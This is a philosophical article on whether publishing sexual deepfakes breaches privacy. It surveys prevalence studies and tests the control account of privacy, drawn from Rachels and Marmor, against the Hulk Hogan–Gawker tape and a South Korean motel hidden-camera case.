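# Sexual deepfakes, privacy and control of information

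## What sexual deepfakes are and the argument that they breach privacy

A sexual deepfake is a realistic image or video, made or altered with machine learning, that shows an identifiable real person naked or in a sexual act in a scene no camera recorded. Machine learning here means software trained on many example pictures of faces and bodies so that it can produce new ones. The word "deepfake" dates from 2017, when a Reddit user called "deepfakes" used deep learning, a branch of machine learning, to put celebrities' faces on performers in pornographic films. The philosopher James Ravi Kirkpatrick notes in *Deepfakes at Face Value* (2026) that people now apply the word to sound, stills and video of any kind, so a politician's cloned voice is also a deepfake.

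The 2017 technique started from an existing film and mostly endangered famous people. Shultz (2026) reports in *Who Gets Deepfaked?*, an audit of European politicians, that a single official portrait or photograph from a public event is now enough to make a deepfake. Anyone with a picture online is a possible target.

Researchers have grown wary of the label "deepfake pornography". Döring and Le (2026) prefer two terms that convey the lack of consent, "AI-generated nonconsensual intimate images" and "AI-generated image-based sexual abuse". *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (2026), a study of such images on the social network X, uses "non-consensual synthetic intimate imagery" for AI-generated depictions of a real person that someone produces or shares without consent. The definition in the first paragraph leaves out consent because a person can agree to a sexual deepfake of herself. Kirkpatrick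 holds that her agreement removes the wrong to her. The cases to explain are those where nobody asked her or she said no. Sexual images of children, real or generated, involve further wrongs, and the argument below concerns only adults.

### How common they are

A team at Australia's RMIT University led the newest count, a survey of more than 7,200 adults in Australia, Britain and the United States. Seven per cent had experienced AI-generated image-based abuse since turning 18, Xinhua's *1 in 15 adults experience AI-generated image-based abuse* (2026) reported on 4 November. That figure covers anyone who had intimate images of them made or altered with AI, had AI-generated images of them shared, or was threatened with the release of such images. Almost 87 per cent of the victims described at least one effect on their lives, such as effects on their health, relationships or work.

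Surprisingly, 10.2 per cent of men in that survey reported the abuse, compared with 3.8 per cent of women, while the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes non-consensual intimate imagery as overwhelmingly targeting women and girls. Threats may explain some of the gap, since a man can be threatened with an image that nobody ever publishes, but that is a guess. Women in the survey did report worse effects, including fear for their safety.

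On the open web, by contrast, Shultz found that 138 women and nine men among 5,872 sitting members of national parliaments in the European Union were "depicted in or associated with" deepfake pornography, or one in fourteen of the female members and one in five hundred of the male members. In a follow-up, *Targeted and Ignored* (2026), Shultz, Heumann and colleagues searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and found 46 women, about one in six of the female members, and four men.

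Those numbers use the phrase "associated with" broadly. Only eight members of the European Parliament, all women, had manipulated sexual imagery live on a site. Another 22 appeared on pages that put a link to a "nudifier" (an app that turns an ordinary photograph into a fake nude) beside their biography or portrait. Much of the remainder consists of search results that persist after a site has removed the material, or that may never have led to any. So the audits are good evidence of whom the trade targets, but weaker evidence of how many fakes exist.

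Two older figures are still cited. In a survey of over 16,000 people in ten countries, 2.2 per cent said that someone had generated non-consensual intimate images of them. The new figure of 7 per cent does not show that the share has tripled, because the surveys covered different countries and the older question did not include threats. A 2019 report by Ajder and colleagues found that 96 per cent of online deepfake videos were non-consensual pornography. This figure describes videos rather than people, and it predates the present tools. Shultz adds that production has become less visible over the past year, after several large public sites closed, so a similar count would now miss much of it.

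### Making, publishing and viewing

Making, publishing, viewing and threatening to publish a sexual deepfake are separate acts that raise different moral questions. The maker and the publisher may be the same person. Publishing here means putting the image where at least one other person can see it, whether on a website with millions of visitors or in a group chat of six. A threat to publish can succeed even if the image never leaves the maker's phone.

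Rebecca Umbach and colleagues asked 7,231 people in the same three countries, very likely the same sample as in the RMIT survey, about their own conduct. According to PsyPost's *Perpetrators of AI sexual abuse often view their actions as a joke*, the study covered making, sharing, threatening to share and viewing sexual deepfakes. Döring and Le report that 3.2 per cent of adults had made, shared or threatened to share them, and 18.0 per cent had viewed them. If the sample is the same, more than twice as many people report having suffered the abuse as admit to committing it. This would be expected if one maker can target many people and few makers admit it.

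The main question is whether publishing a sexual deepfake breaches the privacy of the person shown. The privacy argument is most plausible here, because publishing lets other people see the fake. If the maker never shares it, nobody else sees it, and philosophers disagree about whether making it wrongs the person shown. Viewing raises questions about the viewer's responsibility, but it also matters to the main question, because any effect publication has on a person's relations with others comes through what viewers see and how they then treat her.

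### Harming someone and wronging someone

Most people accept that publishing a sexual deepfake of an unwilling person is wrong. Henry, Beard and Given (2026), in *It's still abuse*, presented short fictional cases to the 7,231 respondents and found strong condemnation, though judgments varied with who the target was and how the perpetrator used the content. Explaining what makes it wrong is harder and requires a few terms from moral philosophy.

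An act is a *pro tanto* wrong if something about it counts against it, even if other reasons could outweigh that. If you break a promise to meet a friend because you have to drive an injured stranger to hospital, you do the right thing, but the broken promise still counts against what you did, which is why you owe your friend an explanation. Although it is hard to think of a decent reason for publishing a sexual deepfake of someone against her will, the term is useful because it directs attention to the act itself. Philosophers who call the publishing *inherently* pro tanto wrong mean that there is always something against it, even when nobody loses a job or sleep over it.

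Here, an *interest* is something it is good for a person to have. A *right* is a claim on other people. If Anna has a right that Ben stay out of her house, Ben has a duty to Anna to stay out. Only some interests give other people a duty. Kirkpatrick, following the philosopher David Owens, uses being liked as an example of an interest that does not. Being liked is good for you, but people who dislike you do you no wrong.

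Harming someone, which means leaving her worse off, is also different from wronging her, which means breaching a duty to her. A baker who opens a better shop across the street may ruin the old baker without wronging him. A trespasser who walks through your empty house and leaves everything as it was wrongs you without leaving you worse off. Philosophers call the trespass a *bare wronging* because the only interest of yours it sets back is your interest in deciding who comes in. Owens calls this an *authority interest*, one that people value apart from any harm that being able to decide might prevent.

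The harm that victims report is enough to explain why most sexual deepfakes are wrong. But a woman's colleagues might pass around a fake of her without her ever finding out. Nobody is openly rude to her, and she is promoted on time. Most people would still say that the man who sent it round wronged her. If harm means distress and damaged prospects, it does not explain why, but an argument from privacy might.

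### The argument from control

A common objection to sexual deepfakes is that they breach privacy. Döring and Le count the violation of "the right to privacy and personal integrity" among the harms of deepfake pornography. In *Sexualized deepfakes as a socio-technical continuation of gendered power*, Mahr (2026) writes that people usually frame the problem as one of privacy, deception or misinformation, but argues that the central harm lies in making and circulating the images without consent.

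The argument that sexual deepfakes breach privacy is still odd in one respect. People usually breach someone's privacy by finding out or passing on something true about her, such as a diagnosis or what happened in her bedroom last week. A sexual deepfake shows a scene that never took place, so viewers learn nothing from it about her body or her sex life.

The *control account* offers a way around this problem. On this account, privacy, or the right to it, consists in control over information about oneself, and that control matters because it helps in our dealings with other people.

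1. Each of us has a strong interest in deciding what relations we have with others.
2. Deciding this requires control over what others can learn about us.
3. Publishing a sexual deepfake of someone without her consent undermines that control.
4. So publishing it wrongs her.

Steps 1 and 2 draw on James Rachels (1975), who tied privacy to our ability to have different sorts of relationship with different people, and Andrei Marmor (2015), who tied it to control over how we present ourselves. Both wrote before the word "deepfake" existed. A person's relationships with her doctor and her sister differ partly because she decides what each of them knows about her. If everyone knew everything about her, she could hardly choose to be close to anyone in particular.

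Step 2 must mean some reasonable measure of control, because nobody has complete control. Acquaintances gossip and draw their own conclusions. A defender of the argument must therefore explain why a sexual deepfake goes beyond what we all have to put up with. The sexual content is presumably a large part of the reason, since sex is one of the things people are most careful to reveal selectively.

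The move from step 2 to step 3 depends on what "learn" means. Strictly, people can only learn what is true. If step 2 uses the word in that sense, step 3 looks false, because a fake gives viewers no facts about the person and so does not affect the control that step 2 describes. If step 2 instead covers everything that others come to believe about us, true or false, step 3 becomes plausible for any fake that viewers take to be real. But step 2 is then a much broader claim, and it is no longer clear that privacy is the right name for what it protects, since a false rumour is usually a matter for defamation law. Neither reading covers viewers who know that the image is a fake.

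There is a smaller gap before step 4, because steps 1 to 3 show at most that publishing sets back an interest. As the example of being liked showed, people often set back each other's interests without wronging anyone. The conclusion also needs the premise that a person's interest in deciding what relations they have with others is weighty enough to give them a right, and so to put others under a duty not to undermine it in this way. Most people would probably grant that premise, but how far the duty reaches still matters, because a duty that ruled out every unwelcome influence on a person's relations would also forbid honest criticism.

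If the argument works, it explains the case of the woman in the office. Her colleagues now deal with her on terms she did not set, whether or not she ever finds out. This explanation falls somewhere between harm and bare wronging, because it does not depend on distress or on valuing authority purely for its own sake.

The philosophers who discuss this argument do not all accept it. Daniel Story and Ryan Jenkins (2023) consider it as one possible grounding for their claim that publishing non-consensual deepfake pornography is inherently pro tanto wrong, but they appeal instead to a right that others not tamper with one's social identity. Story (2023), in *Digital marionettes*, describes this right as protecting a person's ability to live in her social world on her own terms. Sturino (2023), in *Deepfake Technology and Individual Rights*, defends a third candidate, a property right in one's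 own likeness. Kirkpatrick accepts that privacy partly explains why publishing a deepfake is wrong, but objects that it cannot explain why it is wrong merely to make one, or to publish one whose content is already public.

### What to ask of each case

Arguments of this kind are much easier to judge by comparing cases that differ in one respect at a time than by considering them in the abstract. Four questions distinguish the cases.

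- **What, if anything, do viewers learn or come to believe about the person shown?** A leaked recording, a fake that passes for real and a fake that everyone recognises give three different answers, and the strict and loose readings of "learn" come apart accordingly.
- **Was it already public?** It is not obvious how someone can take away control over information that anyone could already look up.
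- **Which relation is affected?** The argument is about relations with others, so it ought to be possible to say whose: a partner's, an employer's, those of strangers who will never meet her.
- **Which step of the argument is under strain?** Doubts about step 3 may call for nothing worse than a better account of what publishing does, while doubts about step 2 threaten the link between privacy and relationships even where the images are real.

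A case can also undermine the argument without refuting its conclusion. If publishing a certain fake plainly wrongs the person shown, but no version of steps 2 and 3 fits the case, then the wrong has some other source and the control account explains at most part of it.

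## A leaked sex tape: Rachels on information and relationships

The control account should work best when viewers see something that really happened and that the person shown meant to keep private. Terry Bollea's lawsuit against Gawker Media is a nearly perfect example. In the mid-2000s Bollea, the professional wrestler known as Hulk Hogan, had sex with a friend's wife at the couple's house, and a camera in the room recorded them. Bollea maintained that he didn't know he was being recorded. In October 2012 the company's gossip site, Gawker, posted an excerpt of less than two minutes with an article about the recording.

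Bollea sued in Florida, and in March 2016 a jury awarded him $115 million in compensatory damages, the sum Sturino gives in *Deepfake Technology and Individual Rights*. A few days later it added $25 million in punitive damages. Gawker Media filed for bankruptcy that June, and the parties settled in November for a reported $31 million.

Gawker's main defence was that the tape was news, because Bollea had made his sex life public himself by talking about it on the radio and describing an affair in his memoir. A Florida appeal court gave this argument some support in 2014, when it lifted a temporary order against the excerpt partly because Bollea's own publicity had helped to make the affair a matter of public concern. At the trial Bollea answered that the boasting belonged to Hulk Hogan, a character, and that Terry Bollea had a private life like anyone else. The jury sided with him, but its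 verdict settled whether Gawker was liable under Florida law, not what was morally wrong with posting the tape.

### Rachels on why privacy matters

In *Why Privacy Is Important* (1975), Rachels begins with the interests that privacy most obviously protects. The chess player Bobby Fischer would lose an advantage if his opponent could listen while he analysed an adjourned game. People also do things alone that they would be embarrassed for others to see. Rachels takes his example from John Barth's novel *End of the Road*, in which the narrator and Rennie Morgan spy on her husband while he thinks he is alone. A patient can lose his job or his marriage if his medical records leak. A bank that investigates a loan applicant may find facts about his private life and hold them against him, though they are irrelevant to whether he will repay.

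Rachels accepts all of these reasons but thinks they leave most of privacy unexplained, because each concerns somebody with something to hide or something to lose. A married couple with an ordinary sex life may have neither, and they still do not want anyone to bug their bedroom. Even when someone does lose something, the loss is not the whole complaint. A woman whose credit rating falls after a report on her sexual behaviour can object both that the bank has treated her unfairly and that her sex life is none of its business. Rachels wants to know what makes something one person's business and not another's.

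His answer starts from the fact that people behave differently with different people. A man may be playful with his children and businesslike with his employees. Rachels disagrees with critics who see this as hypocrisy, as if the man had one real self and disguised it for each audience. Malloggi, in *The Value of Privacy for Social Relationships* (2017), takes Rachels's point to be that each setting calls for a different side of the same personality, so varied behaviour does not amount to wearing "different masks".

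Rachels goes further and holds that the pattern of behaviour, including what people tell each other, is part of the relationship and not merely a sign of it. Suppose you think of someone as a close friend, then find out that he is afraid of losing his job and has told several other people but not you. Unless he has some special reason, you would have to conclude that you are not as close as you thought.

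What people know about each other is also part of the pattern. In a passage that Adamian quotes in *A Theory of Privacy* (2015), Rachels writes that how we conceive of a relationship includes an idea of "what information about oneself it is appropriate for them to have". This is how Rachels explains what makes something someone's business. Your health is your doctor's business because she is your doctor, but it is not your bank manager's unless something about your loan makes it so.

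Finally, Rachels considers what happens when people cannot keep their relationships apart. When an acquaintance joins two close friends, the friends drop certain subjects. Roberts (1993), in *The Ontology of Privacy*, similarly remembers from her childhood how everyone at the family dinner table grew self-conscious when one of the children brought a friend home. Now suppose that the two friends can never be alone. They can keep confiding in each other in front of strangers, which violates their sense of how to behave around strangers, or they can stop confiding and eventually stop being close friends. A husband and wife under constant observation would face the same choice. Rachels concludes that keeping up different relationships requires control over who has access to us and who knows what about us.

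### Applying the account to the tape

Viewers of the Gawker excerpt saw how Bollea behaved in bed with a particular woman. If any behaviour belongs to the relation between two people, that does. (Most of what follows applies equally to her.) Gawker's readers had no relationship with him that made it their business. By posting the excerpt, Gawker gave them knowledge he had kept from them, and so made a decision that belonged to him. Everything they learned was true, so the control argument from the previous section holds here even on the strict reading of "learn".

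Rachels's argument does not fit this case perfectly, though. In his examples, an unwelcome third party changes how friends or a couple behave because they know that somebody is there. By his own account, Bollea did not know he was being filmed, so the camera did not affect his behaviour, and Gawker's publication in 2012 could not alter it afterwards. Publication could change his later dealings with people who had seen the footage and with any future partner, since a man who has once found himself on film is likely to look for cameras. The case therefore depends more on Rachels's claim about what it is appropriate for others to know than on his better-known claim that friends need time alone in order to be friends.

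Rachels also has a good reply to Gawker. The defence treated Bollea's sex life as a single piece of information that he either kept private or released, whereas on Rachels's view people choose what to tell according to whom they are telling. A wrestler who brags to a radio audience is behaving as performers do, deciding how much to tell, in what tone, and how much of it is true. A couple who tell their dinner guests about their disastrous honeymoon have not invited them to watch footage of it. Because Rachels denies that there is one real self beneath the roles, Bollea does not need to claim that Hulk Hogan was a fraud and Terry Bollea the real man, only that he dealt with different people on different terms.

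Gawker has a point where Bollea's boasts and the tape overlap, since he could hardly complain that people knew things he had told them. But the footage contained a great deal that he had never mentioned on the radio. The argument is harder to assess when the content itself is already public.

Someone who defends publication by appealing to news value can admit that Bollea lost control of something and still say that the public's claim outweighed his. Judith Jarvis Thomson, whose 1975 article on privacy Rachels was answering, held that the public has a right to a press that prints whatever it deems newsworthy. She thought this right could be the more stringent one, in which case a newspaper that prints personal information violates no right. One objection, made in a set of notes on her article from Pomona College, is that this can only concern a legal right to privacy. If a friend passes on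 your secret, the usefulness of newspapers has nothing to do with whether he wronged you. That seems correct. Even if Bollea's affair was news, it is hard to see what the footage added to the report except the chance to watch it.

It is also unclear whose relationship with Bollea the tape affected. Millions of people saw the post, nearly all of them strangers who would never meet him. Rachels could say that being strangers is also a relationship with a pattern, and that part of the pattern is not knowing what the other person is like in bed. This is true but a rather weak reply, because nobody cultivates a relationship with several million strangers as he does a friendship. Rachels's account applies better to the people Bollea actually dealt with, such as promoters, neighbours and relatives. Any of them might have watched, and since he could not tell which, he had to deal with all of them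 as people who might have.

### Reiman's objection

Jeffrey Reiman replied to Rachels in *Privacy, Intimacy, and Personhood* (1976). He treated Rachels together with Charles Fried, who had argued that privacy provides the "moral capital" that people spend on love and friendship. For Fried, intimacy is the sharing of information that one withholds from everybody else, so a person who told everyone everything would have nothing left to give a friend. Reiman called this view "both compelling and hauntingly distasteful" (quoted in Roberts). He found it compelling because it explains jealousy, since what you shared only with me is worth less to me once you share it with someone else. He disliked that it makes the value of intimacy depend on scarcity.

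Reiman thought that intimacy consists in a certain kind of caring, a wish on both sides to go through important experiences together. He gave the example of patients who tell a psychoanalyst things they have never told a husband or wife, which does not make them intimate with the analyst. Disclosure could not produce this caring, but it deepens the caring between people who already have it by helping each understand how things are for the other.

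If Reiman is right, Bollea can be just as intimate with a partner who cares about him after Gawker has let strangers see him naked. This rules out one explanation of why publication was wrong, which is that it made his intimate life less valuable by making it public. It also means that the tape need not have damaged his closest relationships.

The psychoanalyst is a bigger problem for Fried than for Rachels, however. Rachels's view requires each relationship to have its own terms, but it doesn't require intimacy to consist in sharing secrets. Analyst and patient are almost a model case for his view. The patient tells the analyst nearly everything, the analyst tells the patient nearly nothing, and neither expects to socialize with the other. If someone published the notes of the sessions, the patient's dealings with the analyst and with everyone else would change, even though the relationship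 never involved the kind of caring Reiman describes. Roberts also thinks that Reiman read the two philosophers unsympathetically.

Reiman's other objection is more serious. If privacy matters because of the relationships it makes possible, then people with no prospect of relationships, such as Reiman's examples of catatonic patients and prisoners in solitary confinement, seem to have no claim to it. Suppose a guard secretly films such a prisoner undressing and posts the film, and the prisoner will never again have dealings with anyone who could see it. The guard has still wronged him. Roberts defends Rachels and Fried by saying that they were writing about privacy between people and had left solitude aside. That is fair to Rachels, who claimed to have found one of the most important reasons for valuing privacy, not the only one. But accepting this defence means conceding that exposing someone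 can be wrong for a reason unrelated to his relationships, and that reason presumably applies to Bollea as much as to the prisoner.

Reiman himself proposes that privacy is a social ritual through which a group acknowledges that a person's existence belongs to him. As Adamian summarizes it, a person must be able to think of his body and his life as his own before he can sensibly claim any personal or property rights. On that view, Gawker wronged Bollea by treating his body as something the site was free to display. The view also covers the prisoner easily, but it makes it harder to say exactly which acts fail to respect the ritual, whereas with Rachels one can at least ask who was supposed to know what.

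### What the growth of data collection suggests

Rachels's theory, written before most people had used a computer, seems to imply that if people lose control over information about themselves, their relationships will become more alike, since everyone will know roughly the same things about them. Norman Mooradian's 2009 reassessment starts from the fact that companies and governments had by then gathered personal information on an enormous scale without this happening. He argues that collecting more will not make it happen either, because the data lack the contextual factors that matter in Rachels's general theory. For example, a shop may have a record of everything a man has bought for ten years without becoming anything like his friend.

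This is an argument about what relationships depend on, not a measurement of them, so a determined follower of Rachels could reply that relationships have become a little more alike without anyone noticing. Still, Mooradian's distinction is useful for the tape. A purchase record gives a fact about a man without showing how he behaves, whereas the excerpt showed how Bollea behaved towards one person on one occasion. Rachels thinks relationships are partly made of such behaviour, so his theory still looks sound when applied to the tape.

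Even there the word "flatten" is wrong. Viewers learned something about Bollea that normally only people close to him would know, but watching him didn't make them his lovers, or even his acquaintances. If that is what made the excerpt invasive, then Bollea's loss was his say over who gets that sort of knowledge, and he lost it whether or not his other relationships survived.

### A value or a right

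Rachels concludes that the control that lets us maintain various relationships is "one of the most important reasons why we value privacy", and that we have good reason to object to whatever interferes with those relationships. This does not establish a right to privacy because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Privacy* points out, one person can be insensitive to another's privacy interests without violating any right.

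Michael McFarland, in *Why We Care about Privacy*, describes the case of Fred Draper, who had a conviction for armed robbery by the age of 16, then turned his life around and became a rising lawyer at a Wall Street firm. A reporter found out about his past and wrote an admiring story about how far he had come. Some of his clients were uncomfortable and asked the firm to take him off their accounts, and the firm eventually let him go. The case shows why privacy matters, as McFarland intends. But the story did more harm to Draper's working relationships than a sex tape might have done, and it is much less obvious that the reporter violated his rights. If damage to relationships were what makes publication a violation, Draper's complaint should be at least as strong as Bollea's.

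Thomson had argued that what people call the right to privacy is only a cluster of other rights, mostly over one's property and one's person. Someone who looks at the picture in your wall safe violates your right that others not look at your belongings, and someone who watches you through the wall with an X-ray device violates your right that others not look at you. Bollea could not have relied on the property rights, because the house and the camera were not his, so he would have needed the rights over his person. Rachels replied that the right to privacy is still a distinctive right because it protects a special interest, our interest in controlling our relations with others.

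Commenting on Ferdinand Schoeman, another philosopher who tied privacy to relationships, Sturino accepts that privacy is valuable for that reason but thinks it would be "difficult or impossible" to build a view of privacy rights on it. Sturino finds it understandable that the target of a pornographic deepfake would say that the fake had harmed her relationships and was morally wrong for that reason, but does not see how she could conclude from this that it violated her privacy rights.

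Sturino states this doubt in a footnote and argues for it only briefly, and in Bollea's case there is a decent reply. A violation of a right need not damage the interest that explains why people have the right. People have property rights partly because they need secure possessions to make plans, but taking an umbrella that its owner has forgotten about is still theft. Similarly, relationships might explain why each of us should have a say over who sees us in bed, while the violation is simply someone overriding that say. Bollea then has a complaint even if nobody he knows ever watched. The prisoner may have one too, if the right belongs to people in general and not only to those who are using it to run a social life. Draper's complaint is weaker because it is doubtful that a person should have the same say over who hears of his convictions.

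This reply works because it is easy to say what Gawker overrode. *The Right to Privacy Unveiled* classes Rachels with those who see the right to privacy as a right to control access to oneself, rather than a right concerning information. The difference matters little with a real recording, since anyone who watched the excerpt saw Bollea and learned something about him at the same time. It matters a great deal with a sexual deepfake, because nobody has looked in on the woman or learned a fact about her sex life, even though the damage to her relationships may be as bad as anything Bollea suffered. A defender of the control account who answers Sturino this way therefore still has to say what the publisher of a fake took from her.

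## A hidden camera: Marmor on control over self-presentation

On 20 March 2019 the South Korean police announced that two men had secretly filmed about 1,600 motel guests in their rooms and streamed the footage live online. CNN (2019) reported that the cameras covered 42 rooms at 30 motels in ten cities, and that the police had found them inside digital television boxes, wall sockets and hairdryer holders. According to NDTV, the two men and two others had posed as guests to install them. Jung (2019) reported in *Two men arrested after using spy cams to live-stream motel guests* that the streaming ran from 24 November to 3 March. Nobody noticed the cameras during that time, partly because some of the lenses were only a millimetre across. The police found no sign that the motels were involved.

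The press reports agree on these numbers. Aju Daily's *Four men caught for live-relaying privacy of 1,600 motel room guests* gives the police count as 803 videos, or about two people per video, and 4,099 members. Only 97 members paid, at $44.95 a month, for extras such as replaying a stream. If all of them had paid for the whole period, the men would have taken about $13,000. The police put the takings at about 7 million won ($6,200), which is less than four dollars per person filmed and means the average subscriber paid for roughly six weeks.

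Unlike Bollea, these guests were not celebrities and had not boasted on the radio, so nobody could call the footage news. Hardly anyone would deny that the men wronged all of them, even any who never found out. Rachels could say that the site's members had no relationship with the guests that made any of this their business. That is true, but Marmor explains more precisely what the men took from the guests.

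### A predictable environment

Marmor (2015) begins *What Is the Right to Privacy?* by saying that most people think there is a general right to privacy, yet lawyers and philosophers disagree so widely about what it covers that some doubt it protects any interest of its own. He argues that the right protects our interest in having reasonable control over how we present ourselves, and what is ours, to others. The same argument appears in a 2014 draft that *Marmor on Privacy* (2014) quotes at length.

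We can't directly control what other people think of us, but we can choose what to do in front of whom. To choose well, we have to predict who will see and hear us. Someone who locks a motel door relies on the door, the walls and the television box working as they normally do. So Marmor thinks that protecting our interest in controlling how we present ourselves means securing a reasonably predictable flow of information. On his definition, you violate someone's right to privacy if you manipulate the environment she relies on without adequate justification and thereby significantly reduce her ability to control which aspects of herself she reveals.

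The qualifications keep the duty from becoming too broad. Marmor thinks, for example, that the tax office should know about your beach house or your account in the Cayman Islands even if you would rather it didn't. Munch (2021) points out in *Don't Look* that Marmor also relies on a theory of rights that explains why people have a right, and why violating it is wrong, by the interests it protects. If that theory is correct and the interest is weighty enough, the theory fills the gap before step 4 of the control argument by explaining why setting back the interest is a wrong.

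Marmor describes the typical violation as follows. You have good reason to think that by doing X you reveal Y to A, and you decide whether to do X on that basis. Then somebody secretly changes things so that X also reveals Y to B, or reveals something else, W, to A. In the motel, X is undressing behind a locked door, Y is what the guest looks like naked, A is whoever is sharing the room, and B is the website's members. The second case, where A learns W, would apply if a receptionist had been watching through the camera. By checking in, a couple reveal to him that they are spending the night together, and the camera would also have shown him what they did in the room.

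Marmor's account fits the motel case better than Rachels's examples do, because it treats the guests' ignorance as central. The guests chose to undress on an assumption that the men had made false, so the men undermined that choice even if no viewer ever met a guest.

Marmor can also explain why it is wrong to spy on someone even when the spy learns nothing new. Munch imagines a person who covertly watches somebody in the shower, having already seen them naked in permissible ways. If losing privacy means that someone gains a justified belief about you, the person in the shower loses none. On Marmor's account they clearly do, because they were relying on being alone.

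Marmor's account has more trouble with viewers who cannot identify the person they are watching. He discusses airport X-ray scanners that could show staff passengers' naked bodies without identifying them, and concludes that this use could not violate anyone's right to privacy. Munch disagrees, and the motel case supports him. The website's members presumably did not know the guests' names. Marmor could reply that a face is enough to identify someone. Lee Ji-soo, who helps South Korean women remove such footage from the web, told CNN that clients feel people on the street would recognise them. But if the camera caught a guest only from behind, in bad light, Marmor seems committed to saying that her privacy is intact, which is hard to believe.

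### Surveillance that everyone knows about

The schema describes a secret change, but Marmor does not think secrecy is necessary. He imagines a government that tells everyone it will listen to and record every phone call from now on. He thinks the policy would still be an unacceptable infringement, because it leaves people too little room to control what they reveal in an important part of life, even though someone who wants a private talk with a friend in Chicago could fly there.

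The same reasoning applies to a motel with a sign at reception announcing that cameras stream from every room. Travellers could stay elsewhere if only one motel did this, but if every motel did, the sign would be no defence. So giving notice does not by itself give people a reasonable choice, and how much choice is reasonable depends on how burdensome the alternatives are.

People will disagree about where that line falls. Marmor's example is a government that keeps only the metadata of calls (who called whom and when) and listens to a tiny random sample. Some people find this outrageous and others don't mind. He attributes the disagreement partly to the vagueness of "reasonable" and partly to how much people trust their government. He does not expect the right to privacy to have precise boundaries.

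### No protected zone

A more familiar way to describe the motel case is that the cameras intruded on a private zone, the room. The philosopher Thomas Scanlon proposed a similar view. According to Pomona College's *Support for the Right to Privacy*, he held that our privacy rights have a common foundation in our interest in being free from certain intrusions into zones defined by convention, such as the home.

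Marmor rejects the idea of a private zone, which he compares to an opaque dome that people carry around with them. Feminist critics have long objected that such a dome hides what powerful men do to women at home, and Marmor thinks they have a point. In his view, privacy does not exist to protect conduct. If it is wrong for him to yell at his daughter in public, it is also wrong at home. We would rather not see the couple at the next table embrace passionately or argue furiously, but that is a reason to protect the public space, not the couple's privacy.

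Marmor makes an exception for "sex, nudity and stuff like that", which is awkward because the motel and sexual deepfakes both fall under it. Couples need somewhere they may have sex, such as a motel room, so here the zone does more than help people manage how they appear. It also makes possible an activity that would be wrong, or at least unwelcome, elsewhere. Marmor could accept this and still say that the cameras were wrong because of what they revealed, but his general argument against zones is weakest here.

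His other reason is that talk of a zone confuses privacy with autonomy, our much broader interest in making our own decisions about our lives. In *Griswold v. Connecticut* (1965) the US Supreme Court struck down a ban on using contraceptives because it violated a constitutional right to privacy. Marmor thinks the decision was right but made on the wrong grounds, since using contraception, like choosing a career, is a matter of autonomy. The motel guests were free to do as they liked, but the cameras showed them to 4,099 people. A law against unmarried couples sharing a room would instead have restricted their autonomy, without showing them to anyone.

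### Thomson's cluster

Marmor argues mainly against Thomson's view that the right to privacy is only a cluster of other rights. He thinks she starts from a sound observation, but believes a single interest lies behind the right to privacy.

Thomson can explain the motel case, since the guests, like Bollea, had rights over their person. We could list everything the men did wrong without using the word "privacy". Thomson and Marmor would also agree that a neighbour does wrong if he finds a way to see a painting that its owner keeps hidden. In Marmor's version, Bob wrongs Mary by undermining her control over whether she shows her painting and to whom. Thomson would say that he infringes one of the rights that come with owning it. Marmor's account makes it easier to see what connects a painting, a phone call and a naked body.

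They differ over control that someone has lost but nobody has yet exploited. Thomson imagines a neighbour who invents an X-ray device that sees through walls. Closing the door no longer guarantees that he cannot look, so on a control account privacy seems already lost. Menges (2024), in *The right to privacy and the deep self*, agrees with critics who find this implausible as long as the neighbour never switches the device on. The motel may be a real example. NDTV reports that the cameras were installed from August, and the streaming began on 24 November. If a camera was idle until then, did the men violate the privacy of a guest who slept in that room in September?

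Nothing she did revealed anything to any additional person, so the schema does not apply. The general definition does seem to apply, since the men had changed the room so that they decided whether strangers saw her. Most guests would be furious to discover an idle camera above the bed, but their anger doesn't settle whether the violation had already happened, because they could be angry about the risk or about what somebody had clearly been planning. Thomson can say that it had not happened, and that installing the camera was wrong because it was preparation for a violation.

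### Fear of abuse

Marmor thinks that the common worry about what others might do with our information is real but mostly not about privacy. There is nothing wrong with a shop having your credit card number as long as it charges you only what you owe. An employer who knows that you have cancer might decline to promote you, and the law protects medical records for that reason, but the interest at stake is in not being treated that way.

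Munch objects that this conflicts with a common and sensible view. People want to keep their address from a violent former partner and their holiday dates from burglars, and it would be strange if such fears had no bearing on whether someone had violated their privacy. He compares pairs of cases that differ only in whether there is a danger of abuse, and argues that the danger affects our judgments. He also explains how the danger could matter even when no harm follows. Someone who rummages through another person's secrets risks finding something that he or others could use against her, and imposing that risk can be wrong even if he finds nothing they could use.

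In the motel case, the danger of abuse was real. The police were still checking whether any of the videos had reached other websites, and a guest having an affair could have been blackmailed. But Marmor can fairly reply that the guests would still have a complaint, apparently of the same kind, even if the men had kept the footage on a private server and been incapable of misusing it. Munch can accept this, because he claims only that the fear of abuse contributes to some violations.

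Marmor's account could also accommodate the fear. How much control people can reasonably want over a fact depends partly on what others could do with it, which is why they guard their medical records more carefully than their shoe size. Munch suggests that his own argument may develop Marmor's account rather than refute it.

A second criticism from Munch is harder to answer. Marmor sometimes writes as if the loss of control fully explained why a privacy violation is wrong, but he also gives several further reasons why control matters. If those reasons explain the wrong, the fact that Bob reduced Mary's control is only part of the explanation. Marmor even discusses a case involving an alien civilization in which control over self-presentation is the only interest set back. He denies that it could be a violation of privacy, which is surprising if control is all that matters. Marmor could reply,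 as Rachels could, that the further reasons explain why people have the right, while the loss of control is what violates it. But then the aliens should count as violating the right too.

### Revealing and appearing

Marmor says that the interest is in controlling how we *present* ourselves, while the violation usually consists in reducing our control over what we *reveal*. The hidden camera reduced both kinds of control, because it made the guests appear naked to strangers by revealing how they really looked. The difference between presenting and revealing matters in the cases that follow.

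On what we can call the *disclosure reading*, the right to privacy protects control over what one reveals. As with the strict sense of "learn", this covers only what is true. On the *appearance reading*, the right protects control over how one appears to others, accurately or not. Only the appearance reading obviously covers a sexual deepfake, which makes a woman appear naked to others without her revealing anything.

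The trouble with the appearance reading is that it makes nearly every serious lie about a person a privacy violation. Suppose a man lies to his ex-wife's new colleagues, telling them that her last employer sacked her for stealing. On the disclosure reading, he has slandered her but has not violated her privacy. On the appearance reading, he has violated it, because he has interfered without justification with how she appears to people she has to work with. A forged reference letter would violate it in the same way.

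Marmor's qualifications don't solve this problem, because they concern the size of the effect and whether the conduct was expected, and don't distinguish lying about someone from exposing her. "Significantly" excludes trivial lies, and the appeal to a predictable environment may exclude a few more, since most people expect a bitter ex-husband to say unkind things.

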